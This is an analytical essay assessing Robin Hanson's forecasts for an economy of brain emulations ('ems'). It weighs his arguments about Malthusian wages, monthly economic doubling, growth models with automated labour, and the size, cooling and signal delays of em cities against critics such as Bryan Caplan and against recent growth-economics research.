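Hanson calls the low em wage Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, gives the usual equations, in which the wage falls as population rises because land is fixed. Births rise with the wage, and deaths fall with it. A high wage therefore makes the population grow, which lowers the wage until births and deaths balance. An invention that raises output makes people better off only temporarily, because the population then grows. In the model used in *The economics of early inequality*, better technology or a better climate raises population in the long run but leaves average food income unchanged.

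Many economic historians think this describes the farming era well. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course, that from 5000 BC to AD 1500 better technology increased the population but did not improve people's lives. Gregory Clark argues in *The Logic of the Malthusian* that the average person in the farming economies of 1800 was, if anything, worse off than our remote ancestors. He rejects Angus Maddison's estimates that income per person in western Europe was $450 in AD 1 and $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Even if Maddison is right, incomes grew by about a twentieth of one percent a year, and the total increase was less than the factor of four that Hanson allows himself.

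English real wages between 1250 and 1870 varied strongly with population swings caused by plague, according to an abstract reposted on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It. This supports the first equation, in which fewer workers means higher pay, but it also shows that wages could move far from equilibrium. More generally, *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* reports that climate, migration, disease and war often kept populations far from equilibrium, and that equilibrium was relevant only in some places and times.

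A flat wage may also have other causes. British real wages hardly rose between 1750 and 1830 even though output was growing. CORE Econ's *Technology and incentives* attributes this partly to machines displacing workers, which weakened the bargaining power of those who kept their jobs.

This looseness matters less for ems. After a plague, a farming population took generations to recover, and wages could stay high in the meantime. An employer who lost half his ems could order more hardware and load archived copies onto it, so em wages should stay much closer to their limit than farmers' wages did.

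The rise in incomes since then is weaker evidence against Hanson than it looks. Caplan, writing at Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but he thinks it finally applies once people can copy minds. The difference is that Malthus's conclusion follows only if population can grow faster than output, and in rich countries it has not. In 1994 Hanson gave two reasons. People with modern incomes and values choose small families, and if economic growth keeps accelerating, output will soon grow faster than the human population possibly could. He added that a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, too few for groups that value large families, such as the Hutterites with nine children each, to take over.

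Neither reason applies to ems, whose numbers can grow as fast as factories make computers. Modern prosperity is a case where the condition failed, so it doesn't refute a forecast for a world where the condition holds. The farming era supports Hanson only indirectly, because farmers had children for many reasons, whereas investors would add ems for profit. His argument is therefore closer to the textbook account of firms entering an industry than to Malthus.

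### Who wants more ems

Bill Woolsey, a commenter at Econlib, objected that the Malthusian story requires a motive for population growth. Farmers multiplied because they enjoyed sex, he wrote, and birth control ended that. He argued that ems are not a by-product of anything pleasant, and that if they are free software for running hardware, it is irrational to build hardware just to use more software. He asked why biological people, if they are in charge, would let society devote nearly all its resources to making more ems, which he thought would be a massive market failure.

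Woolsey had earlier asked Hanson what all these ems would be producing and for whom. Hanson replied at Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what it needs to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. This accurately describes where the output goes. In the worked example, two thirds of it pays for the workers' hardware. But Woolsey was asking why anybody would start such an economy. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, suggested that a billion extra researchers could work on fusion or cancer. That would be a benefit of having more ems, but it doesn't identify who would pay for them.

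The worked example shows why people would fund more copies. When the wage is $10 an hour, someone who funds a copy for $3 an hour has $7 an hour to divide with her, whether or not anyone wants a larger population. Each extra copy slightly lowers other workers' pay, but whoever funds it does not bear that loss. The owners of buildings, land and machines gain from every copy because it makes their property more useful. Their income rises from $15 to $1,500 an hour in the example. In Hanson's scenario the first owners are biological humans, and this gain is why the people in charge would allow the copying.

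Woolsey's charge of market failure applies better to the ems than to the economy as a whole. Until the wage falls to the cost of the hardware, each added copy produces at least as much as it costs, so total income after paying for hardware keeps rising. The existing workers lose what the owners gain. If the workers all agreed to stop copying at $20, they would be better off, but each does better by making another copy while the others hold back.

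He would be right if owners stopped wanting more income. They would then spend their returns instead of building hardware, and the number of ems would grow slowly. But the owners who kept investing would gradually come to hold most of the wealth. The wage would still fall, though more slowly.

### Willing originals, owned or free

An employer who wants copied workers needs someone willing to be copied. The copied lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay might borrow the price of her own hardware and repay it from her wages, so she needs neither savings nor a generous original. Hanson wrote that a few willing lawyers could bring down the pay of the rest, meaning enough of them that they could not conspire to keep wages high. In principle, two rivals are enough. If one person's copies did all the legal work, she could limit their number to keep her fees high, but a second equally good lawyer would gain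 by undercutting her.

They also have to be good at the work and willing to live on very little. Hanson conceded that few productive people today would accept subsistence pay, but he expected investors to look for the exceptions because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Among a thousand scanned people, several would plausibly qualify in most trades, though nobody has measured how many successful professionals would accept such terms. If employers copied only robot-like people, as Caplan expects, they would find willing workers even more easily. Hanson is right to say, in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, that low wages do not depend on which personalities get copied.

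The argument does not require ems to be free, either. In the 2001 model, investors recover their money from the machine's earnings, and Hanson noted that this works whether the machine is an independent worker repaying a debt or somebody's property. If it is property, the wage in the formula is the rent its owner charges. Owned ems cannot refuse to be copied, so the forecast no longer needs willing originals. Hanson told io9 that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages enticed slavers. But ems do not start near subsistence. While an em's work is worth $30 an hour and its hardware costs $3, an owner could keep the $27 difference, so the temptation to own ems would be strongest at the beginning, when people are writing the laws about them.

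### Whether entry stays free

Supply and demand can predict the level wages will move towards if people are free to keep adding copies, but not when wages will reach it. Hanson wrote in 1994 that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers, because jobs differ and people learn most of what they need from colleagues. If wages took ten years to fall to the predicted level, they would not reach it in an em era that lasts a year or two.

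The formula assumes that people remain free to add copies. A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson agrees that a minimum wage could raise pay, though he expects employers to evade it with hidden copies. Ems might also limit copying themselves. In the passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson assumes that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Yet he also forecasts that the thousand most productive clans will earn most wages, know each other very well, and discriminate against less common clans. A small group of sellers like this can keep prices up.

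Hanson has a partial answer in the 1994 essay. If a trade's wage rises above what another upload would accept, even counting the cost of learning the trade, investors will fund copies to learn it. So a cartel of lawyers could be undercut by copies of accountants who learn law, as well as by other lawyers. That should keep wages down in trades that are quick to learn and have many possible entrants. This effect is weaker where employers trust only a few well-known clans, and Hanson expects clans to rely heavily on their reputations.

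## Growth, predicted from past growth and self-copying machines

The speed at which factories build hardware for new ems limits how fast wages in the em economy can fall and how fast the whole economy can grow. With Hanson's doubling time of one month, output multiplies by 2^12, or 4,096, in a year. At today's pace, the world economy would need 180 years to grow as much.

He gives two arguments for such fast growth, one based on machines that make their own parts and the other on the speed of growth in past eras. Caplan quotes both at Econlib and calls the conclusion the book's "single craziest claim".

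### Printers that print themselves

Some 3D printers can make about half of their own components in about three days of constant use. Hanson reasons that if the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He concludes that present manufacturing technology can replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months. As a formula, the copying time is

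t = 3 days × (1 + r)

where r is how many times longer the second half of the parts takes. Hanson tries r = 1, which gives 6 days, and r = 10, which gives 33. If r is 100, the printer needs 303 days. He has a measured time only for the parts that the printer can already make, and the ones it can't make are probably harder. So the answer depends mostly on a guess about r.

The formula also leaves out what the printer needs from other industries. For the economy to double every month, mines, power stations and chip factories would have to grow as fast as the printers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more recent forum post, includes those industries. It uses American input-output data, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the sectors it needs to reproduce itself. With no other improvement in technology,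 such an economy could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction lags and resource depletion. If people consume some of the output and save at moderate rates, doubling takes about two years.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure for robots that build robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The essay tentatively estimates a doubling time of around a year with present physical technology but plenty of machine intelligence to direct the work.

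These estimates weaken the printer argument, since Hanson was also describing present technology. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, compared with twofold for one that doubles annually. Ems would improve the technology, and Forethought thinks that very small machines could eventually double the supply of physical labour in days or weeks. But the forecast then depends on how quickly ems invent such machines, and the speed of today's printers is no evidence about that.

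### Two jumps in the past

Hanson explained the historical argument to a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). In about two million years of foraging, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. After people took up farming, it doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy grew 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson wrote that if the next jump in the growth rate is of similar size, the economy will double in a week to a month. The book gives the same range.

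His own figures give a different range. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, and dividing by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of about three weeks and 13 weeks, or three months. One month is still within the corrected range, though towards the fast end. The range is wider than it sounds, because output would grow 16-fold in a year at the slow end and about 100,000-fold at the fast end.

The published range may come from an older calculation. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy is still slowly approaching. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives about a week to a little over a month. But the factor of 60 assumes that industry doubles every 15 years. If industry doubles every 6.3 years, it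 grows 144 times as fast as farming, and the next growth mode would double every one to two and a half weeks.

In the same paper, Hanson also fitted the data with a sum of four exponential curves. This version has an extra stage between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson suspects that this stage only smooths the transition. If it is real, however, the last two jumps in growth rate were only about 15-fold and 4-fold, and a similar jump from today would give a doubling time of one year or four years.

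| How Hanson describes past growth | Doubling time of industry | Next doubling time, if the jump is like a past one |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures in the 2008 article | 15 years | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Three curves, with adjustable transitions | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Four curves, added together | 15 years | 3 weeks to 4 years |

The data hardly favour one fit over the other. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, and the average error is 1.7 percent for the three-curve fit and 1.8 percent for the four-curve fit. Yet the forecasts run from just over a week to four years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short post to a mailing list in June 1998. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

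He prefers the three curves, but they have predicted growth less accurately. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the four curves predicted 35-fold growth in the twentieth century and the three curves 22-fold. The economy grew 37-fold. The three-curve model also implies that the doubling time should have fallen to about 12 or 13 years by 2020, when industry's contribution equals that of the older economy. According to Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Two slow decades don't refute a model covering two million years, but the shortest forecasts all depend on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has not yet reached.

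The series has 54 data points. DeLong, the economic historian who compiled it, inferred output for most of the older ones from population estimates. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two population estimates from genetic studies. The speed of the foraging economy and the factor of 250 are therefore based on very few numbers. The two jumps between human economies are also too few to show how much such jumps vary. Hanson adds a third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, but he concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

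It is also uncertain whether there were jumps. The Open Philanthropy essay describes a more continuous history, in which the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown. If so, there is no factor of 60 or 250 to apply to the future. Hanson tried a curve of this type, and its average error was 10 percent, much worse than that of his own model. It also implied that world output would become infinite in 2004. A more flexible version might do better. However, one modeller commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a forum post, thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal debate.

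Hanson calls the historical pattern "only a weak clue" but thinks it foolish to ignore, because there are few others. That seems right for the question of whether growth could speed up a great deal, since it has done so before. But the pattern can't show whether the economy would double in a month or a year, and the rest of his forecast depends on that difference.

### Why ems would cause a jump

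Hanson expects ems to continue the pattern of past growth not because of the pattern itself, but because they would replace human labour. Wages account for about two thirds of income, so an invention that replaces labour affects nearly everything. Most inventions improve only a small part of the economy. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a few percent of activity, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would soon run into diminishing returns.

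In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), Robin Hanson gives three ways that machines able to do most human work would speed growth. He thinks that making workers in factories could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. Computers also get cheaper faster than the economy grows, so once most workers are computers, the cost of making workers would fall at that faster rate. And since people improve whatever they use a lot, computers would improve faster in an economy that used more of them.

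Hanson gives a number only for the first effect, faster production of workers. Monthly doubling is 180 times as fast as doubling every 15 years. If faster production of workers accounts for a factor of four, cheaper computers and faster innovation have to supply the remaining factor of 45. Hanson also argues that most innovation comes from builders and users, and little from research laboratories. If so, a city full of ems thinking at a thousand times human speed can't do all the inventing in advance, because things have to be produced and used in the physical economy before anyone can learn from them.

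### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan thinks that "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" would prevent growth of this kind, and that zoning laws alone could be enough. Even in the country with the friendliest laws, he argues, ems would face regulations and shortages of natural resources and good locations. If ems are bad at any crucial task, biological humans will have to do it at their usual speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, he takes the prediction in Hanson's book of growth "much faster" than today's to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

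Hanson answers, in a reply Caplan posted at Econlib, that people could have said the same before farming and before industry. He says obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them, and his book is mainly about what happens after the obstacles are overcome. He also asks whether regulators would hold out when removing the obstacles might let a city or nation dominate the world. Caplan replies that doubling output every month requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles.

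Hanson is right that a bottleneck need not be permanent, but Caplan's point about speed survives this. Take a single obstacle, the time between ordering a factory and opening it. If owners reinvest a fixed share of output, growth follows

g = G × e^(−g × T)

where g is the actual growth rate, G is the rate if factories opened at once, and T is the delay in years. At today's growth of about 3 percent, a six-month delay hardly matters, since it lowers growth to 2.96 percent. For an economy that would otherwise double every month, G is 8.3, and the same delay lengthens the doubling time to nearly three and a half months. Output then grows about elevenfold in a year instead of 4,096-fold. So a delay that nobody notices now would remove most of the growth that Hanson forecasts. But elevenfold growth in a year is still far more than Caplan allows.

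In a shorter piece at Econlib, Caplan wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked him in the comments which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, whatever the technological advance. The question is fair, and listing obstacles without numbers does not answer it.

Caplan relies more on his prior, the probability he gives the claim before looking at the specific arguments. He says that almost all fantastic claims are false and that monthly doubling is about as fantastic as claims get. He thinks one in a million is a generous probability for it, even if ems arrive. Hanson suspects this is only intuition, and that Caplan would have dismissed manned flight just as readily in 1850. Caplan answers that balloons were already flying by then, and that predicting an invention is different from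 predicting that it will quickly transform society.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, suggest a rough way to quantify such doubts. Growth became about 30 times faster after the start of the farming era, until slower population growth stopped it from accelerating. If new bottlenecks appear about once per 30-fold speed-up, a simple rule of probability gives a 40 percent chance of one before growth becomes ten times faster again, and about 60 percent before the 180-fold speed-up that Hanson forecasts. This rule extrapolates from one bottleneck and deserves little trust, but it does show that to justify a probability of one in a million, Caplan would need a reason to think bottlenecks are nearly certain.

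### Growth models with automated labour

Economists who study automation usually ask about growth much slower than the monthly doubling Hanson forecasts, which is about 400,000 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. Their work is therefore a good test of Caplan's view that ems would not even double the growth rate, but a weaker test of Hanson's forecast.

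On Caplan's view of the growth rate, the models are mostly against him. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, find that growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions if machines can do all the work of production. In the simplest case,

Y = A × K + B × L

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is how many machines a machine can build in a year. (B is the output of one human.) Today extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. In this equation they need no people, so output grows as fast as owners build machines. If owners reinvest half of output, monthly doubling requires each machine to build about 17 copies of itself a year. Doubling every year requires about 1.4.

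Hanson's 2001 model, from which he derived falling wages, gives a similar result. Erdil and Besiroglu report that, with conservative figures, growth in the model rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, so output doubles about every two years. Hanson has said that such models can also give doubling times of a year or much less. But with cautious inputs, his most formal work gives a figure much closer to the input-output estimate than to the one in his book.

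Growth depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with no technical progress, a worker who needs about $15,000 of computing gives explosive growth if people save at least 20 percent of output. If the human brain needs ten times as much computing as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Growth in their model is inversely proportional to the worker's cost raised to the power 0.7, so at the same saving rate, monthly doubling would require a worker who costs only a little over $100. An em probably costs more to run than other software that does the same job, because its computer has to simulate cells as well as produce their results. Cheaper hardware could make up the difference, but that would take time.

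Growth also depends on whether machines can do every task or only most of them. Suppose machines do nine tenths of all tasks without limit, and people still do the rest. If the tasks depend moderately on each other, output rises 100-fold and then stops. If people must still do a quarter of the tasks, and the tasks depend on each other more strongly, output rises only eightfold. An economy doubling every month would reach that limit in three months. This is Caplan's worry about a crucial task that ems can't do. It's less serious for ems than for other artificial intelligence, because a copy of a person can by assumption do a person's mental work. But physical work would still require building robot bodies.

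Land and energy limit growth as well as wages. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent. With a share of 5 percent, steady growth is

g = (rate of technical progress) / 0.05

or 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times that rate today. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent. That is a huge acceleration by ordinary standards. But for output to keep doubling every month, technology would have to improve at about 42 percent a year across the whole economy.

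Energy also sets an absolute limit on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and Trammell and Korinek's figure is about five thousandfold. That limit is distant for an economy that doubles every few years, but one that doubles monthly would reach it in 10 to 12 months, unless ems learned to produce much more with each unit of energy. Hanson can point out that the em economy would start small. If it began at a thousandth of world output, it could double ten times before it matched the rest of the economy. But he forecasts growth for the whole economy over a year or two, which is long enough for the limit to matter.

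Technical progress might also speed up, since machines can do research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research adds a lot to growth when machines already do the work of production, but is much less certain to produce explosive growth by itself. Ideas seem to get harder to find, and some research may have to wait for experiments or for experience in the wider economy.

The newer models still omit some of what Caplan has in mind. *GATE* (2025), built by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, includes tasks that depend on each other and resources in fixed supply. It doesn't include regulations that keep people in certain jobs, and it represents the relation between human and machine labour with one fixed number. Erdil and Besiroglu considered regulation separately and judged it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because smugglers defeated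 England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. That is good evidence that a valuable technology spreads, but this took decades, far longer than the whole em era.

### Would other economists agree?

Caplan predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would share his view of monthly doubling. He added that he would be surprised if Hanson found one economist in the field with no earlier connection to futurism or science fiction who thought the forecast plausible.

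Papers can't settle what percentage of economists take explosive growth seriously, because those who write about it are likely to be the ones who do. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Caplan could reasonably discount this, since both worked at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy funded the project. Trammell and Korinek are harder to dismiss as outsiders, because they work at Stanford and the University of Virginia and build on models by well-known growth theorists such as Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. But their paper is theoretical and gives no probabilities. They also agree with sceptics that, on the evidence so far, growth is not rising and AI has had only modest effects on productivity.

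Caplan may well be right about what his colleagues think of monthly doubling, since none of these authors forecasts it for a newly automated economy using present methods of production. But he also accused Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a situation it was never designed for, and specialists in growth theory now apply it to that same situation. They usually get growth many times faster than today's. For growth to rise by only a few percentage points, as Caplan expects, there would have to be a bottleneck that these models leave out, or tasks that machines can't do.

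If the doubling time were a year, other parts of Hanson's forecast would change too. By his count, past human eras lasted between seven and ten doublings. With a doubling every month, the em era would be over in less than a year. With a doubling every year, it could last a decade, which a typical em would experience as about ten thousand years. Wages would have more time to fall to the predicted level. Researchers would have much longer to redesign ems, and governments would have much longer to regulate them. Biological humans would have to keep their property safe from ems for ten years instead of one or two.

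## Bodies, distances and cities, predicted from physics and urban economics

An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person experiences the same signal delay as a thousand times longer. Hanson starts from this physical fact and forecasts that most ems will live in a few enormous cities. The first steps of his argument are as reliable as anything in the book. The later steps depend on urban economics and on ems getting the same benefits from their neighbours as people do.

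### How far apart fast minds can talk

Hanson reasons that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. For a person that is roughly a tenth of a second. For a kilo-em, his word for an em running at a thousand times human speed, it is a tenth of a millisecond. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, but a speaker notices the wait until the answer comes back, so the signal has to make the trip twice. The partner can be at most 15 kilometres away. For other speeds,

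d = c × t / (2 × s)

where d is the greatest distance, c is the speed of light, t is the human reaction time, and s is how many times faster than a person the em thinks. An em at human speed could talk comfortably with another 15,000 kilometres away, which covers most of the planet. At a million times human speed, the two would have to be within 15 metres.

The book's figure of 15 kilometres is right, though a little generous. According to the Internet Society's *Towards Imperceptible Latency* (2013), light takes 32 microseconds to travel the 6 miles across San Francisco. A kilo-em would experience the round trip as 64 milliseconds, which is under the limit. But signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which cuts the distance to 10 kilometres, and switches add more delay.

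The typical speed of an em is much less certain than the delay. Hanson says one advantage of running at a thousand times human speed is that slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. That is true if the economy doubles every month. If it doubled once a year, an em could run twelve times slower with an equally stable career, and could talk without lag across 180 kilometres.

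### Why faster minds suit smaller bodies

Most ems in the forecast need no body, but some do physical work. Hanson expects faster ems to want proportionally smaller bodies. Wescott, who profiled him for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes a kilo-em as roughly two millimetres tall.

The reason is that small limbs move quickly. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, so a body half as long has a quarter of the force but only an eighth of the mass. Its limbs accelerate twice as fast and have half as far to go, so each movement takes half the time. A person 1.8 metres tall, shrunk a thousandfold, would be 1.8 millimetres tall and make each movement in a thousandth of the time, which suits a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. The 7-millimetre upload in Hanson's 1994 essay, at 260 times human speed, fits the same rule.

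The rule works for limbs pushed by muscles or motors, but not for anything that depends on gravity. A pendulum 0.248 metres long swings once a second, according to *On the scale of lengths*, and it would have to be a million times shorter to swing once a millisecond. So a kilo-em could wave its arms naturally but could not walk as people do. If it tripped, it would take about 19 subjective seconds to fall its own height.

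Air would also feel different, because a smaller body has more surface for its weight. A University of Virginia physics lecture gives Galileo's example of a stone with a tenth of another's radius, which has a hundredth of the surface but a thousandth of the weight. A kilo-em's body would have a millionth of a person's surface and a billionth of the weight, so wind would push it about a thousand times harder for its weight. Hanson mentions both effects. Because of them, the em's surroundings would behave in ways a human brain had not learned to handle, even though its body would keep pace with its intentions.

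After Hanson gave a talk in London, an audience member commented on Overcoming Bias that the tiny bodies sounded like science fiction and that the predictions contained too many assumptions to untangle. Hanson replied that the height he predicted was conditional on a certain speed and on wanting natural control of a body, and that the relation between speed and size was very basic physics. He is right about the physics. Another commenter raised a better objection, asking why a boss should need a body at all when she could send "squillions of sternly worded emails". The answer affects whether Hanson's second condition holds, but little else in the forecast depends on it, since most ems work in virtual reality.

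### Cooling a city of computers

Ems who want to be close together have to pack their computers densely, and computers give off heat. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer releases for each bit it erases. In *A Future Of Pipes*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected ordinary chips to reach this minimum around 2035. After that, he argued, designers could save energy only with reversible computing, which erases few bits. Such hardware has to run slowly, because the heat from each operation is proportional to the speed.

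Running faster therefore gets more work out of each processor but costs more in energy and cooling. The cost of a unit of work is

p/s + q × s

where s is the speed, p is the price of the hardware, and q is the price of energy and cooling. This is lowest when the two terms are equal, so a buyer who minimises cost spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't support Hanson's conclusion that pipes would fill about half of the city's volume. Energy takes some of the non-hardware half of the budget, and a cubic metre of pipe need not cost the same as a cubic metre of computer. The figure of half is therefore a guess, though a large share for pipes is likely given his argument that power supplies can be compact and cooling can't.

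Cooling might also limit the size of a city. When a city doubles in every dimension, its volume rises eightfold, but the surface through which fluid can enter rises only fourfold. Hanson answers that in known branching pipe designs, where large pipes feed smaller ones, the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes rises only with the logarithm of that volume, so each doubling of volume adds the same extra share. He also argues that the value a city produces rises faster than this share, so big cities can pay for their cooling.

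A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if pipes take up an ever larger share of a city's volume, they must eventually fill it. The reply was that engineers can raise the pressure instead of adding pipes. Even at the same pressure, the limit is far away. Going from a cubic metre to a cubic kilometre takes about 30 doublings. If the pipes' share grew from nothing to half over those doublings, then at the same rate the city would have to double another 30 times, growing a billionfold, before pipes filled it.

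Animal biology gives a reason for caution. The physicist Geoffrey West attributes the way animals' energy use rises with their size to the limits of their internal piping. In Overcoming Bias' *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson says that he distrusts West's theories, and that if this one is right, evolution never found the efficient designs that engineers have. Evolution may have missed them, but it is also possible that those designs have costs that the logarithm leaves out.

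Hanson's conclusion also requires "big reservoirs of cool fluids like air or water" nearby, and this requirement matters more than he suggests. The upload he described in 1994 would use 16 watts at 260 times human speed, or about 60 watts at a thousand times human speed. A trillion ems at the faster speed would give off about 60 trillion watts. A city that removed this heat by warming water from freezing to boiling would need about two thirds of the Amazon's flow. A city on an ocean might manage this, and more efficient hardware would need less water. Few places could supply enough coolant for a city of that size, even with very good pipes.

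### From lighter traffic to giant cities

By the argument so far, fast ems who talk to each other should live close together, and heat doesn't rule out dense cities. To predict how large the cities would be, Hanson uses agglomeration, the gain in productivity from many people or firms being close together. City size is a compromise between the gains and losses that come with a larger population. Hanson reports that when a city is twice as large, each person in it is about 10 percent more productive and produces 21 percent more patents, but also suffers 12 percent more crime and 34 percent more cost from traffic congestion.

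The figures for patents come from research by Luis Bettencourt and colleagues. In Preposterous Universe's *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self Organizing Cities* (2026), the physicist Sean Carroll remarks that such predictions are "pretty darn accurate" across countries and in the past as well as today. Hanson needs regularities of this kind, and few in social science have been tested so widely. But they were tested in cities where people had to move their bodies around, which emulations may not need to do.

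In a passage that Bet On It reprints, Hanson argues that virtual meetings would remove most congestion for ems, which "could plausibly tip the balance" towards much larger cities. Most ems might then live in a handful of cities, or even in one. He says people today are spread equally across all feasible city sizes, which is a fair reading of Zipf's law. *The Evolution of City Size Distributions* (Gabaix and Ioannides, 2003) gives the law as a rule that the number of cities larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. It follows that cities of one to two million hold about as many people as cities of two to four million.

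In the farming era, by the book's account, each doubling of settlement size held only about 75 percent as many people as the size below. At that rate, settlements of a million would together hold about 6 percent as many people as settlements of a thousand, which are ten doublings smaller. If each doubling instead held a third more people than the size below, settlements of a million would hold nearly 18 times as many as settlements of a thousand. A modest change in this ratio can therefore tip most of a population from small settlements into large ones.

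It is less clear that removing congestion would produce such a change. By the book's percentages, a city whose only drawback was congestion would gain from growing until congestion cost a third of what its people produced. Real cities stop growing long before that, so other things must hold them back, such as rents, long commutes and limits on building. Ems would escape the commute but still have to pay rent for the space their computers occupy. In another chapter, *Infrastructure*, Hanson infers that high rents would make city centres taller and deeper, as they do now, and fill them with denser computers.

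The cost of cooling gives a rough idea of how large the gains from closeness must be for cities to keep growing. If pipes build up over 30 doublings, as in the example above, the next doubling raises the cost of cooling by about a thirtieth. In Hanson's cost formula, the lowest cost of a unit of work is 2√(pq), so an em's thinking would become about 1.7 percent more expensive. Today a doubling raises productivity by 10 percent. Leaving rent and other costs aside, cities could keep growing if ems kept about a sixth of that gain.

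### What ems would gain from closeness

Nobody knows whether they would keep even that much. For the claim that the gains would continue, the book cites a 2014 article that Baum identifies as "a popular media description of Amazon's large data centers". He allows that em cities may be large for similar reasons, but says this does not necessarily follow. Hanson cites academic research for the gains that cities bring today, and uses the press article to extend them to em cities, which no social scientist had studied. The article is weak support because Amazon's data centres show that one company saves money by operating on a large scale, whereas agglomeration, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Trends in Metropolitan Employment Growth* defines it, is what firms gain from being near suppliers, workers, customers and even competitors.

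Hanson was surprised that Baum had any doubts. He replied on Overcoming Bias that he had taught urban economics, and that economists understand in some detail the forces for and against clumping. He expected congestion, a main force against clumping, to decline greatly and most forces for it to remain strong, so he considered the prediction quite safe. The decline in congestion is easy to accept, but Baum was questioning whether the forces for clumping would remain, and Hanson only repeated that they would.

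Caplan objects that telecommuting hasn't done much to enlarge cities so far, and asks whether a virtual being would lose most of the social reasons to live near others. The evidence on the first point is mixed. The Philadelphia Fed reports that American jobs became more evenly spread across metropolitan areas in the second half of the twentieth century, while communication improved. Kotkin (2023), in *The Future of Cities*, writes that cities now extend far out to the periphery and that digital technology is pushing their boundaries further. But Goff, in *Cities Sell Knowledge AI Sells It*, describes a 2021 study in which countries with more internet use had more concentrated populations, and calls the evidence as a whole ambiguous.

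Remote workers, however, think at human speed, so unlike kilo-ems they can talk to almost anyone on Earth without much lag. A reader of Overcoming Bias wrote that cheap communication should encourage ems to disperse, but that if they live fast enough, the delay would draw them together again. Hanson agreed that ems have a reason to clump as long as communication costs less between neighbours, counting the delay. Another reader brought up high-frequency traders, who move their computers ever closer to the stock exchange to save tiny fractions of a second. They are probably the best present example of the effect.

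This answers Caplan's second objection for fast ems, because they would need to be near each other even to chat. It also supports Hanson's claim to Caplan on Overcoming Bias that interaction delays don't depend on how robot-like ems are. Hanson makes the same claim about city sizes, but it is weaker there because city sizes depend partly on how much ems want to meet.

According to a reader of the same post, an economist who had reviewed the book on Amazon objected that Hanson doesn't show what benefits agglomeration would bring in em society. The delay limit only partly answers this. In McKinsey's *What's the future for cities in the postpandemic world?*, the economist Edward Glaeser lists the main benefits for people as sharing infrastructure, learning from those around them, and having better markets for labour and products.

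Ems would still share infrastructure, especially pipes and power. They would also have a strong reason to buy physical goods nearby. A truck travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in nine minutes, which a kilo-em would experience as more than six days.

Big cities would mostly lose the advantage of a large labour market. An employer in a big city today has more applicants to choose from, but an em employer could order a copy of the right worker from an archive on another continent.

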